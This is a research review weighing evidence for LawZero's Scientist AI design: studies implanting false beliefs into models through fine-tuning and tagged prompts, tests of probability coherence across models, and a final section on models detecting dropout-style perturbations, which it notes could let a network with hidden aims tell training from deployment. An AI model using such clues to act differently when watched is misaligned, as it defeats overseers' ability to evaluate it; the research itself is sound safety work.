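Both LawZero and the defenders of next-token predictors rely on the claim that a system can predict agents without being the system that acts for users, and these results support that claim. They don't show that the better predictor is safer to sample from, because if it predicts bluffing more accurately, text sampled from it will also contain more realistic bluffing. The results also raise a practical concern about LawZero's short-term plan to make a guardrail by fine-tuning a leading model, since a model that has already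 had assistant training may underestimate how often people deceive or retaliate.

### What networks treat as true

LawZero's design requires a network to separate what is true from what people say. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied how far a language model does this by trying to make it accept false claims. For each claim, they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a model with assistant training, on 40,000 generated documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

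They then examined the model with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that separate true statements from false ones using only the network's internal activity. When a prompt stated that a false claim was true, an unmodified model often used the claim in its answers, but its internal activity still differed from its activity on genuine knowledge. After fine-tuning on the documents, the probes often could not distinguish plausible false claims from genuine knowledge. The fine-tuned model also defended these claims in debates.

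This result supports Bengio's belief that language models represent something like truth internally, separately from what a prompt tells them to say. But the representation changed to match the documents. This doesn't necessarily mean that it tracks what people say instead of what is true, because a good statement predictor should also change its answer after receiving 40,000 consistent reports from apparently different sources. The experiment therefore can't show whether the statement predictor would do better.

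Claims that conflicted with basic knowledge are more informative. The researchers also trained the model on documents saying that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The probes could generally distinguish such claims from genuine knowledge. This fits LawZero's expectation that facts constrain one another. It also shows a network giving different answers about the same claim depending on how somebody asks, which LawZero wants to avoid.

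Slocum and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models resolve conflicts between claims partly by how often each claim occurs and partly by how trustworthy its source appears. Bengio warned about the tendency to favor frequent claims with his flat-Earth example, and contextualization is meant to strengthen the tendency to favor claims from sources that appear trustworthy.

It also depends on a network learning that some syntax marks a fact. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) suggests that networks can learn such a rule. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train models from three families to treat any text inside a certain tag in the prompt as true. They tested the models on false claims from public datasets, chosen because the original Qwen3-8B model rejected them. Depending on the model and the test, the trained models accepted between 74% and 100%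 of the claims without mentioning the prompt. In one series of tests, acceptance rose from about 16% after training on 100 facts to about 60% after training on 4,000.

This suggests that contextualization is more feasible, but also that mistakes in it are more serious, since the models accepted false claims inside the tag. Bengio tolerates a few errors among the certified facts. That may be justified for a network that weighs each marked fact against the rest of its data, but not for one that has learned to accept anything with the right marking.

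### Whether the probabilities add up

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether current models' direct answers match the answers implied by their other probabilities, a property LawZero wants to train into its predictor. In the investment-fund example, the probabilities about the swindler implied a 0.14 chance that the fund had never lost money. If a model gave those probabilities but answered 0.20 when asked directly, its direct and implied answers would differ by 0.43 in log-odds.

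Potash gave seven models short sets of records, such as the past accuracy of several news sources, and asked for each probability in a separate conversation. No record stated the crucial fact, such as whether a source was careful, so the models had to infer it. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most consistent, with average gaps of 0.08 and 0.12, both less than two percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5 was the least consistent, at 0.37.

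Some of this is noise from question wording, so Potash asked some questions in three ways and estimated how much of the gap remained. Haiku, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had substantial gaps that rewording didn't remove. Longer reasoning wasn't associated with greater consistency.

The best models had no special training in giving consistent probabilities, so LawZero's training method may not be necessary for this, at least on small problems. But consistent answers can still be inaccurate. GPT-6.1 Sol's answers differed from the correct ones, which Potash could calculate, by 0.34 on average, about four times the gap between its own answers. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, so a scaffold could use the gaps as a warning without knowing the right answer.

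DeepSeek V4-Pro was almost exactly consistent on most questions but persistently wrong on a few, which an average can hide. This pattern of error worries people who think a unique optimum clears neither predictor, although nothing suggests that these errors serve a goal. The main comparison used only 90 questions about invented cases. All seven models had also been trained further after pretraining, so the test doesn't show how consistent a model would be with pretraining alone.

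### What LawZero has tested

In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed papers on the Scientist AI design but no results from a trained version. In July, LawZero (2026) had announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker Nvidia to train and evaluate the design's main components at scale.

The page lists one experimental paper, on ordinary language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, by randomly switching off parts of that activity or adding noise to it. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models could often answer perfectly. They could also learn from labelled examples to tell the two kinds of disturbance apart.

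Developers sometimes use dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, to help it generalise. The researchers therefore discuss whether a network could use this disturbance to recognise training. Adding invented future events to the training questions would not hide the clue, because it comes from the network's activity and not from the text. The experiment doesn't show that any model uses the clue to behave differently in training, and developers could remove it by training without dropout. But the clue gives a network with hidden aims one more way to tell training from deployment, and a statement predictor trained with dropout would have the same weakness as a language model.
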